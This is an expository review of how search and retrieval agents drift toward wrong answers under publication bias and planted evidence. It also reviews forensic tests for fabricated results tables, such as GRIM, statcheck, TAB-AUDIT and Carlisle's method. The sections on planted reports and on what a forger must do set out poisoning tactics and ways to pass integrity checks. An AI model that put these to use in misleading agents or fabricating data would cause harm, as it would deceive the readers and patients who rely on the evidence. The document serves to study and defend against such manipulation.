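They use the term *evidence drift* for an agent becoming more likely to give the wrong answer as it reads more. Their theorem uses a simplified agent that answers "beneficial" if more than half of the reports are positive. Each report is positive with probability 1/2 + b, where b is the size of the bias, whether or not the treatment works.

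After t reports, the expected share of positive ones is 1/2 + b. The standard deviation of that share is σ/√t, where σ² = (1/2 + b)(1/2 − b). If the treatment does nothing, the agent is wrong whenever the share exceeds 1/2. That threshold lies b below the expected share, or b√t/σ standard deviations, so

P(wrong) ≈ Φ(b√t / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With b = 0.1 and t = 20, σ is 0.49, b√t/σ is 0.91, and the agent is wrong about 82% of the time. (The exact figure is 76% for 20 reports, because a ten–ten tie counts as "no effect", and 83% for 21.) As t grows, the probability approaches 1. The agent is correctly learning that most published reports are positive, and wrongly treating that as a fact about the treatment.

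The real agent uses a noisy-OR rule rather than counting votes, so Sun and Guo simulated that rule too. The two methods gave nearly the same error rates, rising from 61% to 81% over 20 reports when b was 0.1 and from 71% to 97% when b was 0.2. When the agent extracted null findings with half the confidence of positive ones, the error rate rose to nearly 100%. When successive reports were correlated, it rose only from 59% to 70%. Sun and Guo call their theorem a conservative lower bound on real drift, but the drift in the correlated case falls below that bound.

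The result depends on b, whose value the theorem assumes. If "positive" means a statistically significant benefit, only 2.5% of honest trials of a useless drug would be positive. Kicinski, Springate and Kontopantelis (2015) estimated from 1,106 Cochrane meta-analyses that significant results favouring a treatment were 27% more likely to be included than other results. That preference would raise the positive share to 3.2%, and a vote count would become more accurate with more reading. Selection can be much stronger in other fields. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, estimated that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times more likely to be published than non-significant ones. Even if a thirtyfold preference applied only to significant benefits, it would raise the positive share to only 43%.

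If "positive" means any estimate in the treatment's favour, honest trials of a useless drug split evenly, as the theorem assumes. The 27% preference then gives a b of only 0.003, while the thirtyfold preference gives 0.21. Medicine is probably nearer the lower figure. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine* (Bartoš and Maier, 2024) compared over 68,000 meta-analyses from four fields and found medicine the least affected by publication bias. A large b in a medical search agent would therefore have to come partly from other sources, such as abstracts that play down null findings or software that misses them.

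### What happened on the 140 questions

The table gives the main results. "Drift" is the share of questions that the agent answered correctly at some step but incorrectly when it stopped.

| Method | Average steps | Right, no effect | Right, beneficial | Right, all | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 steps | 2.94 | 47.1% | 81.4% | 64.3% | 7.9% |
| Up to 5 steps | 4.72 | 50.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 11.4% |
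| Up to 10 steps | 8.10 | 42.9% | 82.9% | 62.9% | 14.3% |
| Up to 20 steps | 11.41 | 40.0% | 82.9% | 61.4% | 15.7% |
| Adaptive stopping | 3.71 | 61.4% | 77.1% | 69.3% | 6.4% |

Drift doubled from 11 questions to 22 when the budget rose from 3 steps to 20. This overstates the damage, because the number of correct answers fell only from 90 to 86. The rest of the rise came from questions that the agent had wrong at step 3, got right later and then lost. The agent has more chances to be right at some point in a longer run, so drift tends to rise with depth even if the final answers get no worse.

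Accuracy on the null questions is easier to interpret. The agent answered 35 of 70 correctly with five steps and 28 with 20 steps, a modest decline. Adaptive stopping raised the number correct to 43, but reduced the number correct on beneficial treatments by four. The overall improvement over the full budget was statistically significant (p = 0.019).

A comparison with an ordinary language model also suggests that the literature pushes answers towards "beneficial". Claude Sonnet got 42.9% of the null questions right without documents, but only 31.4% with ten PubMed abstracts in the prompt. Without documents, it got 67.1% of all the questions right, only three questions fewer than the agent with adaptive stopping. The agent's clearer advantages are its balance between the two kinds of question and that readers can trace its answers to papers.

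A high score on null questions doesn't necessarily show that the agent judges evidence well. A version that retrieved only once got 69 of the 70 null questions right (98.6%), but only 11 of the 70 beneficial ones, because it seldom found enough evidence to conclude that anything worked. When Sun and Guo rebuilt this version with another language model, glm-4-flash, it got only 17.1% of the null questions right. They conclude that drift comes from the literature's skew and not from the quality of extraction, but this drop suggests that the extracting model also matters a great deal.

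The agent drifted more often on well-studied subjects. When both the treatment and the outcome matched a standard medical vocabulary, it drifted on 36.4% of questions, compared with 17.3% of the others. It also gathered about twice as many abstracts for the matched questions (12.1 against 6.3). This fits the theorem, although there were only 33 matched questions and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

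### When the agent stops

The first stopping rule measures how much the latest batch of abstracts changed the agent's beliefs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new probabilities q_t and the previous ones:

Δ_t = Σ q_t(L) × log[q_t(L) / q_{t−1}(L)]

The sum runs over the possible answers L, and the agent stops when Δ_t falls below 0.01. If the probabilities of "beneficial", "no effect" and "harmful" go from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09, Δ_t is about 0.005 and the agent stops. If "beneficial" instead rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and the other two shrink in proportion, Δ_t is 0.02 and the agent continues.

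A belief can therefore move by five percentage points and still count as settled. On the null questions, the average probability of "beneficial" rose from 0.21 to 0.43 by step 14, which is less than two points a step and too slow for the rule to detect. The rule probably helps because it ends most searches before the probability has drifted far.

The second rule uses a small neural network that scores the state of the graph from 20 features, such as the number of conflicting links and how much new evidence is arriving. Sun and Guo trained it on 2,998 pairs of snapshots from other questions, each pairing a snapshot where the agent's answer was right with one where it was wrong. The network gave the correct snapshot the higher score in 88.1% of held-out pairs. The agent stops when the score falls more than 0.3 below its highest value so far, or when the last four scores lie within 0.1 of one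 another.

Sun and Guo acknowledge that a stable belief may still be wrong, and they added the neural network to tell good stopping points from bad ones, but it barely did so in the test. The KL rule alone reached 69.3% overall accuracy and 60.0% on null questions, and adding the network changed the null score by only one question, though it cut the average search from 4.29 steps to 3.71. Other retrieval systems can also stop at a stable but wrong answer. The stopping rule in *TASR* (2026), for instance, combines a check that the answer matches the previous round's with an estimate of how likely it is to be correct.

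### If someone plants the positive reports

The formula also gives a rough idea of what deliberate planting would do. This is an inference from the theorem, and Sun and Guo did not test it. Suppose a treatment has no effect, honest reports on it split evenly, and a share f of the reports the agent reads are planted and positive. Then

P(positive) = f × 1 + (1 − f) × 1/2 = 1/2 + f/2

so b = f/2. The table shows how often a vote count would then be wrong.

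| Planted share of what the agent reads | b | Wrong after 20 reports | Wrong after 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 0.01 | 54% | 58% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 67% | 84% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 82% | 98% |

The first row is 50% because a simple majority vote is no better than a guess when the reports split evenly. A 2% share hardly changes that figure, and the agent would have to read about 2,100 reports before a 2% share did as much harm as a 20% share does in 20 reports.

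These figures are for the share in what the agent reads, which can be much larger than the share in the corpus. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) added 770 pages promoting fake brands to 72,039 real web pages, so about 1% of the pages were planted. In runs where a planted page appeared in the search results or among the pages read, ten agents recommended a fake brand 27–69% of the time, depending on the agent and the style of the planted pages. This may be partly because no honest page contradicts claims about a brand that doesn't exist.

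The table also holds the planted share constant as the agent reads. A forger who writes a few pages to match the question will probably get them ranked first. If the first four reports are planted and the rest are honest, the agent gets the wrong answer unless chance tilts the t − 4 honest reports toward the right one by more than four votes. The chance of a wrong answer is then about Φ(4/√(t − 4)), which is 84% after 20 reports, 66% after 100 and 58% after 400, so stopping early makes a wrong answer more likely. Planted reports that agree with one another would also tend to settle the agent's beliefs quickly, and the KL rule stops the search when beliefs settle. The neural network is unlikely to prevent this, because it was trained on searches of the ordinary literature.

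Experiments on planted text show a similar dilution. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) planted five texts per question in databases of up to millions of texts, and these took most of the top ranks. On one set of questions, systems that read five texts gave the forger's answer 94–99% of the time. When they read 50, they still gave it 41–43% of the time, although only about a tenth of the texts were planted. Many of the other 45 probably didn't contain the right answer either. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), this attack works only when the planted texts outnumber those that give the correct answer. The same paper introduces an attack meant to avoid that limit by writing planted text to counteract the correct documents. Counting votes doesn't account for a document that persuades the model to disregard the others.

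In the experiment by Bi and colleagues, two agents recommended fake brands less often when they could search repeatedly than when they had to answer after one search. But the agents seldom checked a brand once they had accepted it. Across 3,600 runs with a prompt that urged caution, the agents visibly accepted a fake brand and then found independent evidence about it in only 23, and they dropped the brand in 17 of those.

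A forger can defeat dilution by supplying new pages throughout the search. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which a single planted page often lost its influence over a long search, while one controlled entry in the results of every query was much more effective. The survey recommends measuring an attacker's power by the number of entries per round. Under the formula, one planted report among the first ten makes a vote count wrong about 62% of the time. After the agent reads 90 more reports, that figure falls to 54% if none of them is planted and rises to 84% if one in every ten is.

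Stopping early therefore helps when a bias runs through the whole literature or every search, but hurts when the planted documents are few and ranked first. An agent could test for the second case by removing its top-ranked documents and checking whether its answer changes.

### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a measure of how far a literature exaggerates its own success. The *null result gap* is

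Δ = P(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful) − P(the hypothesis is true or replicates)

where both probabilities refer to hypotheses that appear in the published literature. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear as successful and about 36% of findings replicated in the project mentioned earlier, which gives a gap of 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates for other fields are 0.60 in drug discovery and 0.35 in cancer biology.

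The definition is useful, but the replication rate is an awkward measure of its second term. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) shows that this rate does not depend on how often journals publish non-significant results. In its example, the effect is real and the replications are designed to succeed 90% of the time, yet only 77% succeed under each of three very different publication policies. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence that the hypothesis was false, and the gap reflects other problems as well as selective publication.

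A better measure of selection compares ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a psychology comparison in which 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of registered reports had positive results. If both groups tested equally plausible hypotheses, the difference corresponds to positive results being about 30 times as likely to be published as negative ones, which is close to Andrews and Kasy's estimate.

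Chauhan also argues that AI systems that do science will amplify the gap, because retrieval favours positive papers, the language model turns mixed evidence into a confident account, and an automated reviewer rewards the result. The paper assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is about 2.18. Chauhan chose these rounded, deliberately cautious values based on related research, such as a study in which language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of summaries. Nobody measured them on an AI system. If all three were 1.1, the product would be about 1.33.

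Multiplying the gap by 2.18 can't give a new gap, because the result for psychology is 1.22 and a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Chauhan says the result is an index, not a probability, but the gap's limit is even lower than 1. If 36% of the hypotheses are true, the gap can't exceed 0.64 even when the system presents every hypothesis as successful, so it can grow by at most 14%. The plausible part of the argument is that the three biases point the same way. To test whether models have absorbed the skew, Lee proposes asking them to predict the outcomes of 200–500 completed clinical trials, but has not run the test.

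### Correcting a known bias and finding an unknown one

The agent drifts because it ignores the bias. If it knew that b was 0.1, it would expect 60% positive reports on a useless treatment and could require a higher share before answering "beneficial". Requiring at least 16 positive reports out of 20 would limit false alarms to about 5%, and an effective treatment that produced 80% positive reports would pass 63% of the time. With this correction, reading more would make the agent more accurate. With 100 reports and a threshold of 69, false alarms would be about 4% and the effective treatment would pass over 99% of the time.

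Andrews and Kasy show that a statistician who knows p(x), the relative chance that a study with result x gets published, can correct the distortion in published estimates. Only relative chances matter, because halving every study's chance of publication would leave the proportions of different results unchanged.

When p is unknown, they estimate it from systematic replications. Without selection, an original result of 3 followed by a replication result of 1 should be as common as the reverse. If journals are ten times as likely to publish a 3 as a 1, the first pattern will appear ten times as often as the reverse among published studies. Their other method needs no replications. It compares precise studies with imprecise ones, like the selection models described earlier, and assumes that the size of the true effect is unrelated to a study's precision. When applied to studies of minimum wages,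 it suggested that significant findings of job losses were about three times as likely to be published as non-significant results.

Sun and Guo tried a simpler correction called trim-and-fill, which estimates missing studies from the asymmetry of a funnel plot. It got 54.3% of the null questions right, better than reading to full depth, but only 61.4% of the beneficial ones. It could be applied to only 75% of the questions. Chauhan would rather supply the missing evidence through databases of null results that AI systems can search.

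Planted reports are harder to correct for because they don't come from filtering real studies, and reweighting can only restore the balance among real studies. A forger can also exploit a correction set for ordinary publication bias. If b is 0.1 and a forger replaces a fifth of the reports with positive ones, the expected positive share on a useless treatment rises from 60% to 68%. The threshold of 69 out of 100 then gives a false alarm about 46% of the time instead of 4%.

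An operator could look for this extra bias by comparing the corpus with a collection the forger can't alter, such as a trial registry, but that takes far more evidence than the forger needs. If honest reports split evenly and 20% of the corpus is planted, the positive share shifts by ten percentage points, which is enough to make a vote count wrong 82% of the time after 20 reports. The operator would need about 190 independent reports from each collection to have even a 50% chance of finding a significant difference of that size. Few medical questions have that many, so the operator would usually have to pool reports across many questions, and a forger who targeted only one would be hard to find.

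## Impossible averages and AI-fabricated results tables

Comparing a corpus with an outside collection takes hundreds of reports, but a single document is sometimes enough to show that a number is wrong, because the figures in a results table constrain one another. For example, if 28 people each answer a question with a whole number, only certain averages are possible.

### The GRIM test

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, introduced the Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means (GRIM) test, which checks whether a reported mean of whole-number data is possible given the sample size. In their invented example, 28 students drink Kool-Aid and then rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, and the study reports a mean of 5.19. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total is too, and the mean is that total divided by 28. A total of 145 gives 5.179, which rounds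 to 5.18, and the next possible total, 146, gives 5.214, which rounds to 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the reported mean is impossible.

In general, a mean M reported to two decimals passes if some whole number S satisfies

M − 0.005 ≤ S / n < M + 0.005

where n is the number of people. The scale can run from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, as long as every answer is a whole number.

The test weakens as samples grow. There are 100 possible two-decimal endings, from .00 to .99, and a sample of n people can produce only about n of them. A wrong mean with a random ending therefore passes by luck with probability n/100, and the test catches it with probability 1 − n/100. For 28 people that is 72%. With 100 people or more, every ending is possible and the test catches nothing. Several wrong means in the same document improve the odds:

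| People per group | Chance of catching one random mean | Chance of catching at least one of six |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | over 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 98% |
| 75 | 25% | 82% |
| 90 | 10% | 47% |
| 100 or more | 0% | 0% |

If researchers average several questions into one score, the tester has to multiply n by the number of questions. Twenty-five people answering five questions count as 125, which is too many to test. Percentages are easier to test. A percentage reported to one decimal is a fraction with three decimals, so the test works on samples of up to 1,000. For example, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, because 246 people are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%. Percentages are probably the best target in an AI system's evidence pool, where survey results are likely to be more common than average ratings.

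### What the other checks recompute

GRIMMER extends the test to the standard deviation. It checks whether any set of whole numbers could produce the reported mean and standard deviation together, according to *GRIMMER basics*, the manual for the free software package scrutiny. Suppose ten people's whole-number ratings have a mean of 3.30, so they total 33. The standard deviation then depends only on the sum of the squared ratings, which must also be a whole number. A standard deviation of 1.20 is impossible because it would need a sum of squares between 121.75 and 121.97. A value of 1.21 would need a sum of 122, which is also impossible. Squaring keeps odd numbers odd and even numbers even, so ratings with an odd total must have an odd sum of squares. A value of 1.25 is possible, with a sum of 123.

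SPRITE reconstructs datasets that fit the reported summary statistics. Suppose 20 people answer on a scale from 1 to 7, with a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 1.57. Only one set of answers fits: eighteen 1s, one 5 and one 7. These numbers are possible, so the reader has to judge whether people would answer that way.

Statcheck finds results such as "t(53) = 1.40, p = .02" in an article, recalculates the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (here 53, two fewer than the number of people), and flags any mismatch. The correct p-value here is 0.17.

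*The validity of the tool statcheck* reported that statcheck had a sensitivity of 85.3–100% and a specificity of 96.0–100%, depending on the settings, so its false positive rate was at most 4%. But the software reads only results in strict American Psychological Association format. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) cites a reanalysis of the same evaluation, which counted the results the software couldn't read and found a sensitivity of only 52%. Few web pages use that format, so an AI system would need a language model to extract the numbers first, and the published error rates might not hold with that extra step.

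### Most failures are mistakes

Brown and Heathers searched 260 articles from three leading psychology journals and found 71 that they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible mean, and 16 contained several. They requested data for the 21 most worrying articles. They received data or enough detail to check nine, and all nine contained real reporting errors.

The causes were mostly ordinary mistakes. Some authors had given the wrong sample size or ignored missing answers. One had used a spreadsheet formula that selected the wrong cells, and others had miscopied numbers. In one case, software rounded 8.4448 to 8.445 and the author then rounded that to 8.45. These nine authors may not be typical, because someone who had invented data would have had good reason not to reply.

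GRIM is therefore a good test for unreliable numbers but a poor one for forgery. If nearly all the authors in this sample were honest, about half of honest testable articles fail GRIM. If one article in 100 were forged, only about 2% of the articles that failed would be forgeries, even if the test caught every forgery. Counting only articles with many inconsistencies as failures would raise that share to about 4%.

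Recalculating the t-statistic from the reported means can help separate typing errors from invention. Suppose two groups of 44 people have means of 5.36 and 4.77, and the researcher correctly reports a t-statistic of 2.31 but types the first mean as 5.63. The typed mean is impossible, and recalculating t from it gives 3.36, so the mismatch suggests a typing error. In the study of flying pigs, the reported t of 3.56 follows exactly from the impossible means. Brown and Heathers regard such a match as a possible sign that someone made up the means and put them into an online calculator. In their story, the author had added 0.40 to one group's real mean and subtracted 0.40 from the other's.

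Their preprint gives the control group's supposedly real mean as 4.27 for 27 people, which is also impossible because the nearest whole-number totals give 4.26 and 4.30. The error doesn't weaken their argument, and it shows how easily someone can write down an impossible mean when they don't calculate it from data.

According to its manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, statcheck also wrongly flags one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, when the result goes the other way. Corrected statistics can cause problems too.

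GRIM can also wrongly flag valid numbers when the tester misunderstands them. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each participant's attractiveness score as a single rating and found impossible means. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible. A missing zero can also change the result. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 passes if the researchers rounded to one decimal, but fails if they meant 3.40.

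The same commentary discusses a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group and reported means of 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest possible totals give means of exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which normally round up to 5.68 and 5.78. The commentary counts both as borderline failures, but Brown and Heathers accepted rounding in either direction, so software that applied their rule would not have flagged either mean. The journal later retracted the trial article after concerns about its data and p-values.

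An automated checker has to find the right sample size, recognise combined scores and choose a rounding rule. Brown and Heathers themselves misread a combined score in one of the nine articles. The task is harder in a retrieval system that splits documents into chunks, because the sample size may be in one chunk and the mean in another. An operator should run these checks on whole documents before indexing them.

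### Likelihood mismatch in fabricated tables

Many results tables contain no averages of whole numbers. A typical machine learning table, for example, lists the accuracy of several systems on several tests. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for statistical differences between real and invented tables of this kind.

They collected 1,012 recent papers by human authors on natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. They then had GPT-4o write 976 fabricated papers on similar topics. It used abstracts of related papers to produce each complete article, including results tables, without running any experiments. Together the papers contained 5,284 tables. To test whether the method worked on a model it had not been trained on, they used 197 fabricated papers from GPT-5.2, with 203 human papers for comparison. Three doctoral students who looked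 at 50 of the tables did only moderately better than guessing.

The central idea is that a language model can easily copy the wording of a scientific table but has more trouble inventing realistic results. A separate language model measures this with *perplexity*, which is high when the model finds a text hard to predict. If the model gives the tokens (the pieces of text it processes) probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

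perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

The program calculates one perplexity for the table's digits and another for its words and layout with the numbers hidden. If d is the first minus the second, the mismatch score is

score = sign(d) × log(1 + |d|)

With a perplexity of 20 for the digits and 8 for the words, d is 12 and the score is about 2.56. A high score means the numbers are unusual compared with the surrounding text.

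The full detector adds features such as the number of rows and columns, and statistics of the numbers in the table. The fabricated tables were often too tidy. In GPT-4o's tables, 42% of columns rose or fell steadily from top to bottom, and the most common value made up 20% of the numbers, compared with 19% and 11% in human tables. The detector takes the median of each feature across a paper's tables, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, uses these medians to produce the final score.

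The table compares versions of the detector with two existing methods for detecting AI-written text, Binoculars and a variant of DetectGPT. AUROC is the chance that a random fabricated paper scores higher than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For versions that use a language model to measure perplexity, the figures are for GPT-2.

| Method | Papers fabricated by | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
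|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT variant | GPT-4o | 0.397 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Binoculars | GPT-4o | 0.683 | 38.5% | 10.8% |
| Mismatch score alone | GPT-4o | 0.637 | 14.4% | 4.4% |
| Table structure alone | GPT-4o | 0.963 | 85.1% | 4.9% |
| All features | GPT-4o | 0.987 | 93.3% | 5.4% |
| All features | GPT-5.2 | 0.883 | 21.8% | 5.4% |

The detector caught 93.3% of GPT-4o's fabricated papers but only 21.8% of GPT-5.2's. At a base rate of one fabricated paper in 100, about 15% of its flags would be correct if the forgers used GPT-4o, and about 4% if they used GPT-5.2.

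In Huang and colleagues' results, the shape of the tables was a stronger signal than the mismatch, which they present as the key one. Shape alone reached an AUROC of 0.963, while the mismatch alone reached only 0.794, even with the best of the three language models they tried. The detector may have learned mainly what GPT-4o's tables look like when it follows one template. A forger could change how the tables look by asking for more columns or by copying the layout of a published table.

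The threshold is also uncertain, because they set it using only 51 human papers. In a smaller rerun, a version based on perplexity caught 90% of GPT-5.2's papers but also flagged 15% of the human ones. The full detector flagged 17 of 1,469 papers (1.2%) from a leading conference. That is below their 5% target for false positives, so all 17 could be false alarms. They rightly treat the flags as reasons to look more closely and don't accuse anyone.

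The comparison also lacks papers in which an AI system ran real experiments and wrote up the results. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the detector is detecting invented results or just how AI systems format tables.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also review the paper. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write AI research papers without doing any research, using tricks such as exaggerated improvements and proofs with hidden gaps. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed them. The team set the acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR, a major AI conference. Papers that claimed exceptional improvements were accepted most often, at a rate of 67% under the stricter threshold and 82% under the more lenient one.

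The reviewers often gave good scores to papers they had flagged. When o3 raised a concern about a paper's integrity, it still gave that paper an acceptance-level score 26–52% of the time, depending on the trick.

The team then gave the models 100 papers, half of them real submissions and half fabricated, and asked directly whether each contained invented or unsupported results. In one setup the models also wrote a review, and in the other they only looked for fabrication.

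| Model | Setup | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | With review | 81.6% | 44.9% |
| o3 | Detection only | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| o4-mini | With review | 0% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | Detection only | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | With review | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Detection only | 24.0% | 12.0% |

The 98% figure is nearly useless because o3 also flagged most of the real papers. If one in five retrieved papers were fabricated, a flag from that setup would raise the chance of fabrication from 20% to only 23%, and a flag from o3's other setup would raise it to 31%. In the reviews, asking for the check raised the share of papers with an integrity warning from 57% to 86%, but it perversely also raised the share accepted at the stricter threshold from 28% to 44%.

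These 2025 models read each paper once, without tools. Newer systems are much better at finding numerical errors, at least when they run calculations. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve AI reviewers. Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, found 42% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers with a one-sentence prompt. With detailed instructions and the same underlying model, it found 91%. It wrote and ran Python scripts only when it had the detailed instructions. The best systems also found 91% of the numerical errors in the machine learning papers.

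For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly false, though this is a share of flags, not a false positive rate. The planted errors were also contradictions inside real papers, such as percentages that add up to more than 100, and a fabricated paper with consistent numbers has no such contradictions.

Newer agents can still miss obvious fabrication. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a task in which an agent reviews a paper whose experimental results all end in the same digit. If final digits were random, the chance of this with just 20 results would be one in ten billion billion. Only Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 noticed. The same model in another agent program, Hermes, did not. An operator would therefore do better to run a short script that counts final digits than to rely on an agent to notice.

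Auditors judge research more accurately when they can see how the results were produced. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in the methods of AI-produced research. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would give about 50%. With the records of the work, they were right 81.5% of the time. Documents in an evidence pool rarely come with such records.

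Even with the records, checking that a number exists does not show that it was reported correctly. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values reported for the wrong experiment, measure or run. These numbers appear in the agent's own files, so a program that only searches for them accepts almost all of them. A better checker traced each number to the result it was supposed to describe, and the claims it certified were usually correct. But most of the claims it could not certify were also traceable, so failing to verify a number is weak evidence that it is false.

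### What a forger has to do to pass

The arithmetic checks are easy to defeat. A forger can have a program draw 28 whole numbers between 1 and 7 for each group, adjust them until the groups differ, and calculate the means, standard deviations and p-values from them. The results pass GRIM, GRIMMER and statcheck because they are calculated correctly from a complete dataset, even though the data are invented. SPRITE won't reveal anything odd either if the invented answers are spread out plausibly. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, also conclude that correctly calculated fabrications can pass such checks, and expect forgers to adapt as the checks become routine.

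A forger can pass GRIM without a dataset by changing a mean of 5.19 to 5.18, or by claiming 200 participants instead of 28. Simulated data may still fail other tests, such as whether the groups in a trial are too alike, but those tests have their own assumptions.

People who invent summary figures without simulating any data, or who alter real results by hand, are still likely to fail. A language model that writes a table as text, without running code, should fail for the same reason. If its means had random endings, a table with four means from groups of 28 would contain at least one impossible value more than 99% of the time. The rate would be lower if the model used endings such as .50 more often, since any even-sized group can produce them, and zero if the groups had 100 or more members.

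Once software has extracted the numbers, each check takes almost no computation, so it is worth running even if it catches only careless forgers. The greater risk is in how an operator uses the results, because honest authors make arithmetic mistakes that a forger who simulates data avoids. Suppose a pool has 90 honest articles and 10 simulated forgeries, all testable, and honest articles fail GRIM at the rate that Brown and Heathers found. Deleting every article that fails would remove about 46 honest ones and no forgeries, raising the forged share from 10% to 18%. Deleting only those with many inconsistencies would raise it to about 13%.

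An operator should therefore stop the system from using any impossible number, and check the rest of the document more closely if it contains several. Passing the test should not make a document more credible, since a competent forger's document would also pass.

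## Trial groups that are too alike or too different: Carlisle's method

In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the treatment, and therefore how much the groups differ beforehand in age, weight or blood pressure. Most trial reports list these baseline measurements in their first table. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, developed a method for checking whether the differences in that table are about as large as chance would produce. The method can reveal a problem even when every average in the table is arithmetically possible.

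A p-value calculation assumes that the groups differ only by chance. At baseline that is true by design, because nobody has been treated yet. Baseline p-values should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% below 0.05, half below 0.5, and 20% above 0.8.

Invented tables often break this pattern. Barnett (2023) explains in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* that fabricators tend to make the groups very similar so that the paper will pass peer review, which produces too many p-values near 1. Other fabricators don't know how random data behave and make the groups too different, which produces too many p-values near 0.

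### Combining a table into one number

Suppose a trial has 50 patients in each group and their ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The standard error of the difference in average age is 2 years, so a difference of half a year has a p-value of 0.8. One in five comparisons in honestly reported trials is at least that close, so one such result is unremarkable, but ten in the same table are more surprising.

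Carlisle's method calculates each p-value in two or three ways, including a simulation that allows for rounding, and keeps the value closest to 0.5 because it is the least suspicious. Like p-curve, it then combines the k p-values using Stouffer's method, which adds their normal scores and divides the sum by √k to give a single score, Z.

The score for p = 0.8 is 0.84. Ten such scores add up to 8.42, and dividing that sum by √10 gives 2.66. Only about 0.4% of properly randomised trials would have groups at least this similar.

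That figure assumes that the ten comparisons are independent, but tall patients also tend to be heavy. If chance gives two groups almost the same average height, it will probably give them similar average weights too, so the second comparison adds little evidence. When every pair of scores has a correlation r, the divisor becomes √(k + k(k − 1)r). With r = 0.4 it is 6.78, Z falls to 1.24, and the tail probability rises from 0.004 to about 0.11. (A p-value ignores the direction of a difference, so the measurements themselves would have to correlate at about 0.7 to produce this.)

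Different trials don't share patients, so this problem mostly disappears when a tester combines many trials by one author. Ten trials that each have a tail probability of 0.11 have a combined probability of about 1 in 20,000. An author who makes the same reporting mistake in every paper could still produce such a result without fraud.

### What the method has exposed

In his best-known case, Carlisle reported in 2012 that the baseline data in many trials by the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii were very unlikely to have come from proper randomisation. Klang and Olsson's *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (2026) reports that the investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers. A later analysis of trials by another anaesthetist, Yuhji Saitoh, gave similar results. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate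 of data inaccuracies in medical trials* describes a third case, in which journals retracted papers by the Schietroma group that had informed the World Health Organization's guidelines on oxygen during surgery.

The method also flagged PREDIMED, an influential trial of the Mediterranean diet, with a combined p-value below 10⁻²¹. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated, retracted the paper and published a corrected version. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, attributes all his earlier discoveries except this one to deceit. The test correctly detected a problem with the trial, but it could not show whether anyone had lied.

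### Why a flag is not a finding of fraud

Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, calculate the effect of correlation between baseline variables. They express each baseline difference in standard errors and sum the squares to get L². In honest data, L² averages k, the number of variables, whether or not the variables are correlated. But its variance is 2k if they are independent and 2k² if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation therefore makes very small values of L² much more common, so a tester who ignores it will suspect honest trials too often.

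The table shows how often a test with a nominal 5% false positive rate would flag an honest trial as too alike.

| Correlation between every pair | 5 variables | 10 variables | 25 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 18% | 34% | 50% | 60% |

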